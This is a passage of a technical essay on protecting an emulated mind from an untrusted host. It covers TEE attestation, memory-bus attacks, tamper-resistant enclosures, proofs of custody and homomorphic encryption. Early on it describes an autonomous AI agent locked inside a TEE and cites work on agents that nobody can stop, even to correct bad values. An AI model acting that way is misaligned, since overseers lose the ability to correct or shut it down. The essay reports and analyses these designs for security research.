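2. The program confirmed that the email account had no recovery options, then changed its password to a new one that it generated inside the TEE.
3. It did the same with the Twitter password, linked the account to that email address, and removed every phone number, connected app and open session.
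4. The TEE then produced a signed report that included the account's name.

The program posted every 30 minutes. It also held the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. This was simpler to arrange because the program could generate that key inside the TEE from the start.

The report covered the operating system, the program and the account name. Anyone could download the published files and compare their hashes with the report, but two problems made this less conclusive. Phala acknowledged that people couldn't yet rebuild the operating system exactly from its source code. The makers also couldn't publish the file that specified which program to run, because it contained passwords for other services. Phala instead provided a zero-knowledge proof, which showed cryptographically that the file named the right program without revealing the file itself. The proof didn't show what the file's other settings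 were.

The largest gap was the language model. The agent's program and memory ran in the TEE, but it sent its questions to a model through an outside service, OpenRouter, which the makers openly trusted to pass on the model's real answers. Someone at that service could have written the agent's posts, and the signed report would still have been valid. If someone protected Ruth this way, the TEE would hold her diary and passwords, but her brain would run elsewhere. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that TEEs, cryptographic proofs and repeating the calculation elsewhere are each insufficient for agents that rely on an outside model. A developer with the newer GPUs could put an openly available model inside the protected area too. Twitter and the email provider could still take over the account, because they would control their own systems.

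The makers also programmed the agent to reveal its passwords to them after seven days, so that they could recover the account if something went wrong or transfer it to a new AI. Until then, the passwords existed only on one machine, so a breakdown could have lost the account for good. According to the project's own description, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, a truly autonomous AI needs an irreversible transfer of control. The timed release did not meet that standard. The signed report was good evidence that the makers couldn't post during the first week, but someone who checked it in the second week could have wrongly concluded that they still couldn't.

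The makers could also have unplugged the machine at any time. Later projects have gone further. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes agents that run in TEEs, hold their own money and pay for their own computing, and that nobody can stop, even to correct bad values.

### What happens after launch

A launch report describes how Ruth's machine started, and she might run for years afterwards. If her software contains a flaw, an attacker could send a message that makes the software overwrite part of its own memory. The TEE would treat this as the program's own action, and a new report would show the same launch hash. Asad and colleagues write that attestation identifies software but doesn't establish that it is safe or that nobody has corrupted it since.

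Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a system presented at a security conference in 2026, address this by recording everything that enters the protected program. They start from the observation that such attacks begin with an input the user didn't intend. A recorder hashes each input before the program receives it and adds it to a chain:

m[n] = H(m[n-1], e[n])

Here e[n] is the nth input and m[n] is the record so far. The user's computer repeats the calculation with the inputs the user meant to send. If the two results differ, someone has added, removed, changed or reordered inputs. The recorder runs with higher privileges than the program, so an attacker who takes over the program can't erase the record of the input that let them in.

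This added 0.47% to the time needed to train a small language model and at most 1.4% to database work. The largest increase was 18.3%, for running a tiny image-recognition model. But the experiments covered short, well-defined jobs, and the current version works only if the person checking knows all the inputs.

Nobody outside knows everything Ruth sees and hears. Her brother knows what he said on Sunday but not what her clients told her on Monday, and she may not want him to. The recorder could publish a separate hash for each input, so each person could find their own messages in the list. Her brother would then know that his call had arrived unchanged, but he couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar hash came from a client or an attacker. If Ruth's simulated body and home ran inside the TEE, their signals wouldn't count as outside inputs, and the list would be much shorter.

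Neither a replay nor matching records can reveal harm from genuine inputs, such as a client's lies. Huang and colleagues treat a crash caused by a legitimate input as a reliability problem rather than a security problem.

### Can Ruth check for herself?

Ruth could ask for a signed report and verify it as her brother does. But if the company is running her outside a TEE, it can defeat this check in the same ways it can defeat her morning hash check. For example, it can edit her memory of AMD's root key to match a forged report.

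A secret key would give Ruth a better argument that she is on a protected machine. Suppose the company has only an encrypted copy of her, and her brother's laptop sends the decryption key only to a machine whose report has passed every check. When Ruth wakes up, she can reason that nobody could have started her without the key, and that her brother would send it only to a protected machine.

The arrangement protects her even if she never thinks about it, because someone who has only the encrypted file can't run her or make precise edits to her. But her reasoning depends on her memory of the arrangement. The former employee with an old, readable checkpoint could give that version of Ruth a false memory of her brother's precautions and a false key, then start her on an ordinary computer. She would reason in the same way and be wrong. To rely on the argument, Ruth must already trust that nobody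 has altered her memory, which is part of what she wanted to find out.

If Ruth knows that such a forged copy exists and accepts Elga's principle of equal odds, she should think there is only a 50% chance that she is the protected one, even after a successful check.

Her brother can check more reliably because the company doesn't control his laptop. He sends a new random number, the software around Ruth signs it with the private key inside the TEE, and he checks the signature against the public key in the report. The forged copy can't produce that signature. The software should hold the private key instead of Ruth, because a caller might persuade her to reveal it.

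Her brother could then send her a signed message confirming that she is safe. If she is in the TEE, the company can block the message but can't forge one that her software will accept. If she isn't, the company can forge both the message and her software's check of it. She therefore can't rely on a confirmation to know that she is safe, though her brother could still act on what he knows, for example by refusing to send the key again.

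Inside a TEE, Ruth's software could also detect some false information from the host. Asad and colleagues explain that the software can compare the host's description of the processor with a list supplied at launch. It usually can't check data from devices such as cameras. Recent AMD chips provide a clock whose rate the host can't alter, but Ruth would still need a signed message from outside to be sure of the date.

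### When the root of trust fails

Every check the brother makes depends on the secret inside the chip, which attackers have extracted. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) described an attack on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack uses only software, but the attacker must fully control the server, including the firmware stored on its motherboard, as a hosting company does.

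AMD had designed the signing keys to limit the damage from old, flawed firmware. The chip hashes a root secret repeatedly, and older firmware receives a value that has been hashed more times. Since nobody can reverse a hash, someone who breaks the old firmware shouldn't be able to calculate the keys for newer versions. Shen and Qin used a weakness in old firmware to get the root secret itself, which let them calculate the key for any version.

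With that secret, a host could run Ruth without protection and send her brother a report showing a fully updated TEE. His laptop would accept the signature and send the decryption key. The host could then copy her, and replacing the processor afterwards would not delete the copy.

Shen and Qin reported the first part of the attack to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the second on 8 April. AMD issued a security notice about the first part. It said the second needed no action because it depended on the first, which used a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD had patched that flaw in newer firmware, but a dishonest host can reinstall the old firmware. The safest response for the brother would be to reject all reports from Milan chips, but he could do that only after hearing about the attack.

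The attack doesn't show that newer AMD chips have the same weakness. But Shen and Qin list other software attacks on SEV-SNP, including one in which the host inserted code through configuration tables that the launch hash didn't cover.

Using chips from two makers wouldn't necessarily help. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who breaks into the protected virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, because that machine handles the data before the GPU does. If the processor and the GPU each had an independent 5% chance of a serious failure while Ruth was living there, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 - 0.95², or nearly 10%.

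## What protects a mind from someone who holds the hardware?

Today's server processors give Ruth little protection from a company that can open the case. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat TEEs with a cheap circuit board, and a fourth followed in September 2026. Banks keep their secret keys in much stronger enclosures, but these are usually no bigger than an expansion card. The other defence is for someone trustworthy to keep the machine and sign a statement that they do.

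### Attacks on the memory wires

Most of a running program's data sits in memory modules, which plug into slots near the processor. In all four attacks, the attacker controls the server's software and fits a small board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot.

| Attack | Made public | Memory | TEEs affected | Cost of parts | Time at the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | under $1,000 | under 45 minutes |
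| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | under €50 | brief access |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | under $1,000 | about 15 minutes |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | minutes |

Current cloud servers use DDR5 memory, and DDR4 is the previous generation. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, passes on a figure of three minutes for TEE.fail.

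WireTap records encrypted data as it travels along the wires. The researchers used it to obtain a key for signing Intel's attestation reports. They then used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the network's master secret. Battering RAM redirects the processor to the wrong memory locations, so the attacker can corrupt protected data or replace it with an older version.

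Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their board from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted the signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign a report for any software on any computer. They also presented a report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, and ran AI software without protection while passing NVIDIA's check. On an AMD machine, they recovered a key belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's reports.

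A stolen Intel key would let the hosting company deceive Ruth's brother, just as the secret from AMD's Milan chips would. But each report identifies the processor it came from, so if the brother expected reports from 900 different servers, the company would need a key from each. At 15 minutes per key, one technician would need 225 hours to get them all, or about six weeks of work.

### Why encrypting the memory isn't enough

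These processors encrypt each block of data using a secret key and the block's address:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The encryption doesn't vary between writes, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. If a location keeps switching between two values, someone watching the wires can't read either value but sees the same two ciphertexts recur. Once they work out what one ciphertext stands for, they can recognise it every time. Chuang and colleagues used a dictionary of such ciphertexts to recover keys.

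Reading Ruth's memories this way would probably be much harder, because the strengths of her connections take many values that nobody knows in advance. But the company wouldn't need this method if it could use a forged report to get her decryption key from her brother.

The formula also means that an old ciphertext remains valid, so the processor can't detect whether the data it reads back are the latest version. The device described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) blocks writes to memory, so the processor goes on using the old data. AMD's table of page owners stops the host's software from putting an old page back, but blocking a write has the same effect as putting one back.

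On Intel machines, De Meulemeester and colleagues copied the readable memory of a protected virtual machine, then restored the original data so that the virtual machine kept running without detecting the copying. They also gave their own virtual machine the launch hash of a legitimate one, and it passed attestation.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted these attacks by mixing in a value that changed with every write. But it could protect only 512 megabytes, less than a millionth of Ruth. Intel gave up this protection on servers so that SGX could cover as much as a terabyte. It has since discontinued the older version, partly because it reduced speed, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai 2026).

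### What the chipmakers promise

Intel and AMD reply that their products don't promise to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Both companies had already excluded physical attacks in their technical documents. But KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, describes the companies' technology as a way to shield data even from the cloud provider, and a cloud provider always has physical access to its own servers.

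A chipmaker may still fix a problem it never promised to prevent. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates against a different physical attack, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The weakness in the memory encryption is harder to fix because it lies in the circuits, which Intel has indicated no update can change.

No hardware fix seems to have reached server processors by late 2026. In September, Sakurai called it unrealistic to wait for one, and the DDRop attack defeated a fully updated Intel system the same month. An optional Intel setting blocks part of that attack but does not stop it from forging the launch hash. In November, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported that AMD was building protection into the back of the silicon. This apparently applies to AMD's Versal line of reconfigurable chips, not its server processors,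 and would not by itself protect data on the wires to memory.

### Enclosures that erase their secrets

For decades, banks have kept keys in hardware security modules, small computers designed to destroy their secrets if anyone breaks in. A typical module works like this:

1. A mesh of fine conducting tracks, usually set in resin, surrounds the computer on every side.
2. A battery-powered circuit constantly measures the mesh. A drill would break a track or connect two that should be separate.
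3. Other sensors watch for abnormal voltages and for extreme cold, which can preserve the contents of a memory chip after the power goes off.
4. If any sensor raises an alarm, the circuit erases the keys.

The US government's standard for such modules, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels. The highest requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases every unprotected secret. In 1998, IBM's 4758, an expansion card used by banks, reached the top level of an earlier version of the standard. But an enclosure, like a TEE, doesn't protect against flaws in the software inside it. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge extracted keys from a 4758 without touching the mesh, by exploiting a flaw in the banking software that IBM supplied.

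Some newer designs use a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny random differences between manufactured objects. The device measures these differences each time it starts, so it stores no key while it is off. Researchers at the Fraunhofer institutes in Germany have applied the idea to the device's enclosure, using a foil whose electrical properties vary at random across its surface. Drilling through the foil changes those properties, which prevents the device from producing its key. While the device is running, though, the key is in its circuits, so it still needs tamper sensors.

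Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann proposed a rotating enclosure in 2022. A fine mesh is difficult to manufacture, so they used a coarser one and spun it around the computer at high speed. An attacker would have to work on a moving target or stop it, and an accelerometer on the mesh would notice if it slowed down. At angular speed ω and distance r from the axis, the acceleration is

a = ω²r

At 1,000 turns a minute, a sensor 10 centimetres from the axis measures about 112 times the acceleration of gravity. If the mesh slowed by a tenth, the reading would fall to about 91. The mesh can have gaps for cooling air, so it could enclose a more powerful computer than a resin-filled module.

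### When the secret is a mind

A bank loses little when it erases a key, because another module holds a copy. If Ruth ran inside such an enclosure, an alarm would erase the key to her memory and turn her state into noise. Without a backup, that would kill her. A careless builder or a failed air conditioner could set off the alarm as easily as a thief could. Ruth might still prefer this risk to the risk of being copied and tortured.

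If Ruth were backed up every night, she would lose at most a day. But the backup needs a key that survives the alarm, and a thief could try to steal that key instead. Ruth's brother could divide the key among five friends so that any three could reconstruct it. The friends would also need a rule about when to use the key. Otherwise the company could ask Ruth for a client's password, drill into the enclosure if she refused, wait for her friends to restore her, and ask again.

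Size is a further problem. If Ruth ran on 900 servers, each in its own enclosure with a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, the chance of a year with no false alarms would be

0.99^900 ≈ 0.012%

or about one in 8,500. On average there would be nine a year, and each would destroy part of her running state.

One large enclosure would avoid this, but the 7,100 GPUs she might need would give off about seven megawatts of heat, at a kilowatt each. A sealed card typically has to shed only a few dozen watts. At 1,000 turns a minute, the edge of a rotating mesh ten metres across would move faster than sound, and a robot arm could follow a slower mesh more easily.

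Technicians would also have to open the enclosure to make repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, Ruth's hardware would have nearly two such faults a day. If one in ten required a replacement part, technicians would have to open the enclosure about once a week, and Ruth would have to move out of it first each time.

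### Proving who keeps the machine

It may be more practical to keep the servers in a guarded building and prove to the brother that they are there. An ordinary attestation report shows which software a processor has loaded but not where the processor is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

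A proof of custody adds a signed statement from whoever keeps the machine. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, has four steps:

1. The data centre obtains each processor's unique number from a report or certificate that it has checked against the chipmaker's own signature.
2. It puts the number in a certificate, signs the certificate and publishes it.
3. The brother's laptop checks Ruth's attestation report as usual, then checks that the processor number matches one in the data centre's certificates.
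4. If the data centre sells a machine or finds that someone has broken into it, it revokes the certificate.

A thief who extracts the signing key from a processor at home still can't pass this check, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to that processor's number. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The system supports Intel, AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator.

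Intel's platform ownership endorsements work in much the same way, but only for Intel's TEEs. Intel now distributes the endorsements with its attestation software. AMD can issue a signing key that identifies a particular cloud provider, but it intends these keys for cloud companies rather than for any organisation that owns a server.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes data center execution assurance, which uses a second security chip (a TPM) that the cloud provider certifies. The brother's laptop would check that the TPM's and the TEE's reports of how the machine started match, so nobody could combine genuine reports from two different machines. When the customer rents a whole physical server, the method can also check the host's software. Sakurai objects that getting a report from the TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and that attackers have found separate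 ways to break TPMs.

Another group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members can visit a data centre to see a machine, and a majority must approve each entry. This is slower, but the brother wouldn't have to rely on one company's word.

### Corrupt and compelled custodians

If the company Ruth distrusts also owns the building, its signature proves only that the company has the machine. Proof of who holds the machine is more useful when the company rents servers from someone else. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a large cloud provider would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking a customer's machine.

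A provider's reputation suffers only if people find out. KU Leuven warns that someone with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that such an attack on a large data centre would take several people to get the equipment past the guards, install it and retrieve the data, and any of them might talk. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that an attacker could avoid the guards by planting the Battering RAM board or a modified memory module before the server is delivered. The data centre might then sign a statement in good faith about a machine that somebody had already compromised.

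A government could also force an honest custodian to cooperate. The Ritual engineer's post gives the example of US national security letters, which can forbid the recipient to tell the customer about them. The US issued over 11,000 in 2023. These letters can demand only certain records, such as a customer's name and billing details, so investigators who wanted Ruth's memories would need a warrant or some other legal order, and some of those are secret too.

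The post also speculates that chipmakers keep the root keys of the processors they sell, and that a government could demand these as well. The TEE would not protect Ruth from a government that had both the chipmaker's keys and the host's cooperation. Moving her abroad would only change which government could give the orders.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, defends it on more modest grounds. In remarks quoted in the post, Glaze says the purpose is to make forced disclosure too expensive, since a single whistleblower could ruin the provider's business, rather than to remove the customer's need to trust the host. That might be enough for a translator with ordinary clients, but a government might pay almost any amount for an emulation who knew another country's military secrets.

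### More than one host

Ruth could avoid depending on a single custodian by having several hosts run her at the same time on the same inputs. If one host altered her, its results would differ from the others'. But each host could also leak her secrets. If each of n hosts has an independent chance p of being corrupt, the chance that all are corrupt is p^n, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 - (1-p)^n, the same formula as for repeated attempts to get a password from her.

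The table assumes that p is 5%, and that corrupt hosts work together and can get around their TEEs.

| Hosts | All corrupt, so nobody notices an edit | Most corrupt, so the edited Ruth wins a vote | At least one corrupt, so her secrets can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.1% | 23% |

Adding hosts therefore strengthens integrity and weakens confidentiality. One honest host is enough to show that something is wrong, but her brother needs an honest majority to tell which version is right. The gain in integrity also depends on the hosts being independent. Five data centres in one country could all receive the same court order. Spreading them over five countries makes them less likely to all alter her in the same way, but gives five governments a chance to read her mind.

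This method creates extra copies of Ruth, as replaying her life does, so anything terrible that happened to her might happen to five people. She could instead have the hosts split a single calculation so that none of them saw all of her, but this would be much slower.

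## Could a mind run in encrypted form on a host it does not trust?

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, so in principle a company could run an emulated mind without learning what it thinks. With current methods the mind would run thousands of times slower, and the company could still damage it without being able to read it. The speed estimate is based on encrypted language models, which are far smaller than an emulation. The other claims are based on mathematics and philosophical argument.

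### Calculating with unreadable numbers

A toy scheme shows how this works. Ruth's brother chooses a secret key, 1,001. To encrypt a digit m, he adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key:

c = m + 10r + 1001q

He decrypts a number by dividing it by 1,001 and reading the last digit of the remainder. He encrypts 3 as 3 + 20 + 57,057 = 57,080, and 2 as 2 + 10 + 34,034 = 34,046. The company adds the two encrypted numbers and gets 91,126. When the brother divides that by 1,001, the remainder is 35, so the answer is 5. If the company multiplies the encrypted numbers instead, it gets 1,943,345,680. The remainder is then 276, so the answer is 6. The company has computed 3 + 2 and 3 × 2 without learning the inputs or the answers.

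An attacker could break this scheme quickly because its numbers are so small. Practical schemes replace them with polynomials that have tens of thousands of coefficients, but they also rely on noise that grows with every calculation. In this example, the noise is the random multiples of 10 that hide the digit. One multiplication turned the remainders 23 and 12 into 276. If the company multiplies by 34,046 again, 276 becomes 276 × 12 = 3,312, which is larger than the key. The brother then gets a remainder of 309 and reads 9 instead of 2, the last digit of 3 × 2 × 2.

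In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way to continue calculating indefinitely, called bootstrapping. The brother gives the company an encrypted copy of the secret key. When a value becomes too noisy, the company uses that copy to run the decryption procedure as an encrypted calculation, so it never sees the value or the key. The result is a new encryption of the same value, containing only the noise that the procedure added.

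Bootstrapping is slow. In *MOAI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed every step of running BERT-base, a small language model, under encryption on one GPU. Bootstrapping took about three quarters of the total time.

Nonlinear steps also slow the computation, because these schemes can only add, multiply and shuffle numbers. A neuron fires if its voltage passes a threshold, and no combination of additions and multiplications reproduces a sudden jump exactly. Engineers approximate the jump with a polynomial, but a closer match needs more multiplications, which add noise and require more bootstrapping. Even picking a language model's most likely next word is difficult, because it means comparing encrypted numbers. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this 24 to 35 times faster than earlier methods.

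The polynomials are accurate only within a chosen range, and outside it they can be far off. MOAI reports that an earlier system allowed for values from -8 to 8 in one step of BERT, when the real values ran from -20 to 10. Engineers set the range by running the model on ordinary text and adding a margin. If they set Ruth's range by running her through ordinary days, a moment of extreme fear might push some values outside it and scramble part of her state. No error message would appear, because the company can't read the values.

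Encrypted computation also can't skip unnecessary work. An ordinary emulation could ignore silent neurons, but when the emulation is encrypted, the company can't tell which neurons are silent, so it has to calculate all of them at every step.

### How much slower would she run?

The best measurements use Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model with eight billion parameters. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare their system, THEMIS, with their adaptation of an earlier one, THOR. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that divides the work among several GPUs. Both papers report how long the model took to read an encrypted text of 128 tokens. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports how long the model took to write each new token.

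To express these times as a slowdown, we need the time for the same work without encryption. *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) gives a simple approximation for writing one token:

time ≈ 2P / B

P is the number of parameters, each two bytes long, and B is the speed at which the GPU reads its memory. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it reads eight billion parameters in about 5 milliseconds. Processing a 128-token text takes about as long, because the GPU must fetch the same parameters and the arithmetic needs only about 2 milliseconds at full speed.

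| System | Task | Hardware | Time | Slowdown compared with 5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, adapted | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 1,651.9 s | 330,000 |
| THEMIS | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s | 73,000 |
| TurboFHE | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s | 19,000 |
| TurboFHE | Read 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | 5,000, with eight times the hardware |
| Cachemir | Write one token | GPU | under 100 s | up to 20,000 |

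Writing is the closer parallel to a mind, because each token depends on the one before, as each moment of Ruth's life does.

At a slowdown of 10,000, one second of Ruth's experience would take 2.8 hours, a half-hour call with her brother about seven months, and one subjective day about 27 years. This assumes that the hardware would run her at normal human speed without encryption. Hardware that could run her unencrypted at 10,000 times human speed could run her encrypted at normal speed, but each hour of her experience would cost $20,000, based on the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an unencrypted emulation.

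The slowdown is even greater when compared with a server that handles many requests at once. NVIDIA measured about 28,800 tokens a second on one H100 serving a similar model this way, or 35 microseconds per token. Cachemir's 100 seconds is nearly three million times as much machine time. *MOAI* reports 2.36 minutes per text for BERT-base, but only when the GPU processes 256 texts together. The whole batch takes about ten hours, and someone running a single mind would not benefit from the batching. *Energy Consumption of TLS, Searchable Encryption and Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) found that small neural networks used about 100,000 times as much energy under encryption.

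For Ruth, these figures are probably too optimistic, because the experiments encrypted only the text. The company running THEMIS can read the model's parameters. Ruth's memories and values are in the strengths of her connections, so those would have to be encrypted too. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one, roughly 30 times as long judging from the timings that Fan and colleagues give for one layer of Llama. A system designed for encrypted parameters might do better.

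Memory would also be a problem. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, calculated that Llama-3-8B, which normally fits in 16 gigabytes, needs 112 terabytes once its parameters are encoded for encrypted calculation. They reduced this about a hundredfold by exploiting a symmetry in how the scheme encodes unencrypted numbers, but the method can't compress encrypted parameters. Without that saving, Ruth's 1.3 petabytes would grow in the same proportion to about nine exabytes, enough to fill several hundred thousand large disks.

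Encryption also makes the results slightly less accurate. When MOAI gave Llama-3-8B encrypted inputs, the model's scores on three language tests fell by 0.4, 0.6 and 2 points. Small errors matter more for an emulation like Ruth than for a model that answers one question and stops, because she would carry each error into the next moment of her life.

But these systems are improving quickly. TurboFHE is more than 17 times as fast as THOR on the same type of GPU. A further hundredfold speedup would cut the time needed to run one subjective day from 27 years to about 14 weeks. That would still be too slow for a translator, but someone who mainly wanted to stay alive and private might accept it.

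### Dividing a mind among several hosts

Multiparty computation protects data by splitting them instead. Suppose three companies must calculate with the number 42 without any of them learning it. The brother picks two random numbers below 100, say 17 and 58, and chooses the third, 67, so that the last two digits of the sum are 42. He gives each company one of these numbers, called a share. Any two shares are consistent with every possible secret number, so two companies that pool their shares still learn nothing about it.

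To add 42 and 30, each company adds its share of 30 to its share of 42, and the new shares add up to 72. Multiplication is harder, since it mixes shares that different companies hold. A common method uses two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, which someone has prepared and split into shares in advance. To multiply x by y, the companies reveal only d = x - a and e = y - b, which look random because a and b are. They then use

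xy = c + db + ea + de

Each company can calculate its own share of the right-hand side, but the companies must exchange messages to find d and e for every multiplication.

These messages cause much of the delay. PUMA, a system published in 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama. *EncFormer* (2026), which combines multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption, ran three smaller models about 30,000 times slower than normal.

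Distance adds a delay that faster chips can't remove. Suppose a simulation updates Ruth 1,000 times for each second she experiences, each update needs ten rounds of messages, and a round trip between the companies takes 50 milliseconds. Each second of her experience would take at least 500 seconds to run. Putting the companies in the same city would shorten the delay but also make it easier for one government to compel them all.

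If all three companies pool their shares, they have a complete, readable copy of Ruth, and neither she nor her brother could detect it. With the 5% chance of corruption assumed earlier for each host, the chance that all three are corrupt is about 0.01%. If each company ran its own readable copy of her, the chance of a leak would be 14%. But any one company could now stop her by withholding its share. The brother could use a scheme in which any two companies can continue without the third, but then any two corrupt companies could also read her, and the chance of that is about 0.7%.

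### Tampering without reading

Encryption keeps data secret but doesn't stop someone from changing them. In the toy scheme, the company can add 1 to 57,080 without knowing what that number stands for, and the brother will decrypt a 4 instead of a 3. Jayashankar and colleagues acknowledge that homomorphic encryption doesn't guarantee a correct result. The speeds for THEMIS also depend on the assumption that the company may try to read the data but will follow the rules.

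The company runs Ruth's program, so it knows which encrypted numbers belong to which part of her brain. It could multiply every signal from her hippocampus by zero, which would act like a brain injury, or double every signal in the pathways that carry pain. It could replace last night's encrypted state with last month's. Most schemes also have a public key that lets anyone encrypt data, so the company could start a copy of her and give it any experiences it liked.

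Encryption prevents the company from seeing the results. It could ask a copy for a client's password 5,000 times, but it couldn't read any of the answers. It also couldn't adjust her loyalty by trial and error, because it couldn't tell which edits had worked. Encryption therefore defends well against interrogation and precise editing, but poorly against crude damage or someone who only wants her to suffer.

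To detect tampering, her brother needs evidence that the company ran the right program on the right data. Repeating the whole calculation would provide it, but some calculations are much easier to check than to perform. Suppose the company says that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The brother picks a random list of numbers, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. If he chooses each number in r from a million possibilities, a wrong C has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

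Proof systems extend this idea to whole programs. The company produces a short certificate, which the brother can check without repeating the work or seeing the private data. Producing the certificate takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. A GPU normally finishes such a run in well under a second, so proving the run took thousands of times longer than doing it. The calculation was also unencrypted. If proof slowed Ruth by a factor of 1,000 and encryption by a factor of 10,000, and the two factors multiplied, one second of her life would take nearly four months to run.

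A second company could check the work more cheaply by repeating the encrypted calculation and comparing hashes. It wouldn't need the secret key, so it couldn't see Ruth. Encrypted calculations use whole numbers, which should avoid the rounding differences between GPUs that complicate an ordinary replay. Repeating the calculation only doubles the cost, but it doesn't work as a check if the companies collude, and it creates a second encrypted Ruth.

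Multiparty computation has its own defence against tampering, which takes less computation. The companies hold shares of each secret number x and of a tag, αx, where α is a secret number that no single company knows. A company that secretly adds 5 to x must also add 5α to the tag to avoid detection. If α is 64 bits long, the company's chance of guessing it is about one in 18 billion billion, so the others will almost certainly find the change when the tags are checked.

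### Who holds the key?

Someone who uses an encrypted language model encrypts their own question and decrypts the answer, so nobody else needs the private key. It is harder to decide who should hold Ruth's. Her clients and her brother can encrypt what they say to her with the public key, but somebody needs the private key to decrypt her replies.

If her brother holds the secret key, every word she speaks must pass through his laptop before it reaches a client. He could also read her whole mind if the company sent him her encrypted state. She would then rely on the company and her brother not to cooperate, much as she would rely on three companies not to cooperate with each other in multiparty computation.

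The key could instead be divided among five friends who would decrypt her speech together and refuse to decrypt anything else. But they can't tell encrypted speech from an encrypted memory, so the company could send them a piece of her memory labelled as speech. If they passed the decrypted result to a supposed client who worked for the company, the company would have the memory. To prevent this, the friends would need a proof that each item came from the part of her program that produces speech.

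A sealed module like those banks use might do this job, since it would need to hold only a key and a small decryption program. It would check the proof, decrypt the message and encrypt it again for the right client. This again requires trusting whoever made the module. Obfuscation might instead hide the key inside a program, but it is far less developed.

Decrypted speech can reveal the secret key. THEMIS, TurboFHE and Cachemir all use a scheme called CKKS, which treats the noise as a small error in the answer. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021 that someone who sees exact decrypted results can use those errors to work out the key. A client who secretly worked for the company could do this even if Ruth told them nothing important. Adding fresh random noise to each result before releasing it prevents the attack but makes the results less accurate.

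The company can also see when she receives messages and roughly how long they are. It learns less from the time she takes to think, because an encrypted calculation takes the same time whatever the numbers are.

### How long would the encryption last?

A thief who steals Ruth's encrypted state today can keep it until someone finds a way to decrypt it. The thief could then run the copy as well as read it, and Ruth can't change her childhood the way she could change a stolen password. If her brother later moves her to a stronger encryption scheme, the stolen file will still use the old one.

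Faster computers are not the main danger. MOAI uses settings for which the best known attack should take about 2^128 operations. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 11 trillion years to carry it out. If computers doubled in speed every two years for 50 years, the attack would still take about 320,000 years.

A mathematical discovery could do far more. If a scheme had a 1% chance each year of a complete break, the chance of at least one break would be about 39% over 50 years and 87% over 200. Nobody knows the real rate, but such discoveries do happen. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased AI models had found weaknesses that had always existed in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which governments adopted to withstand quantum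 computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

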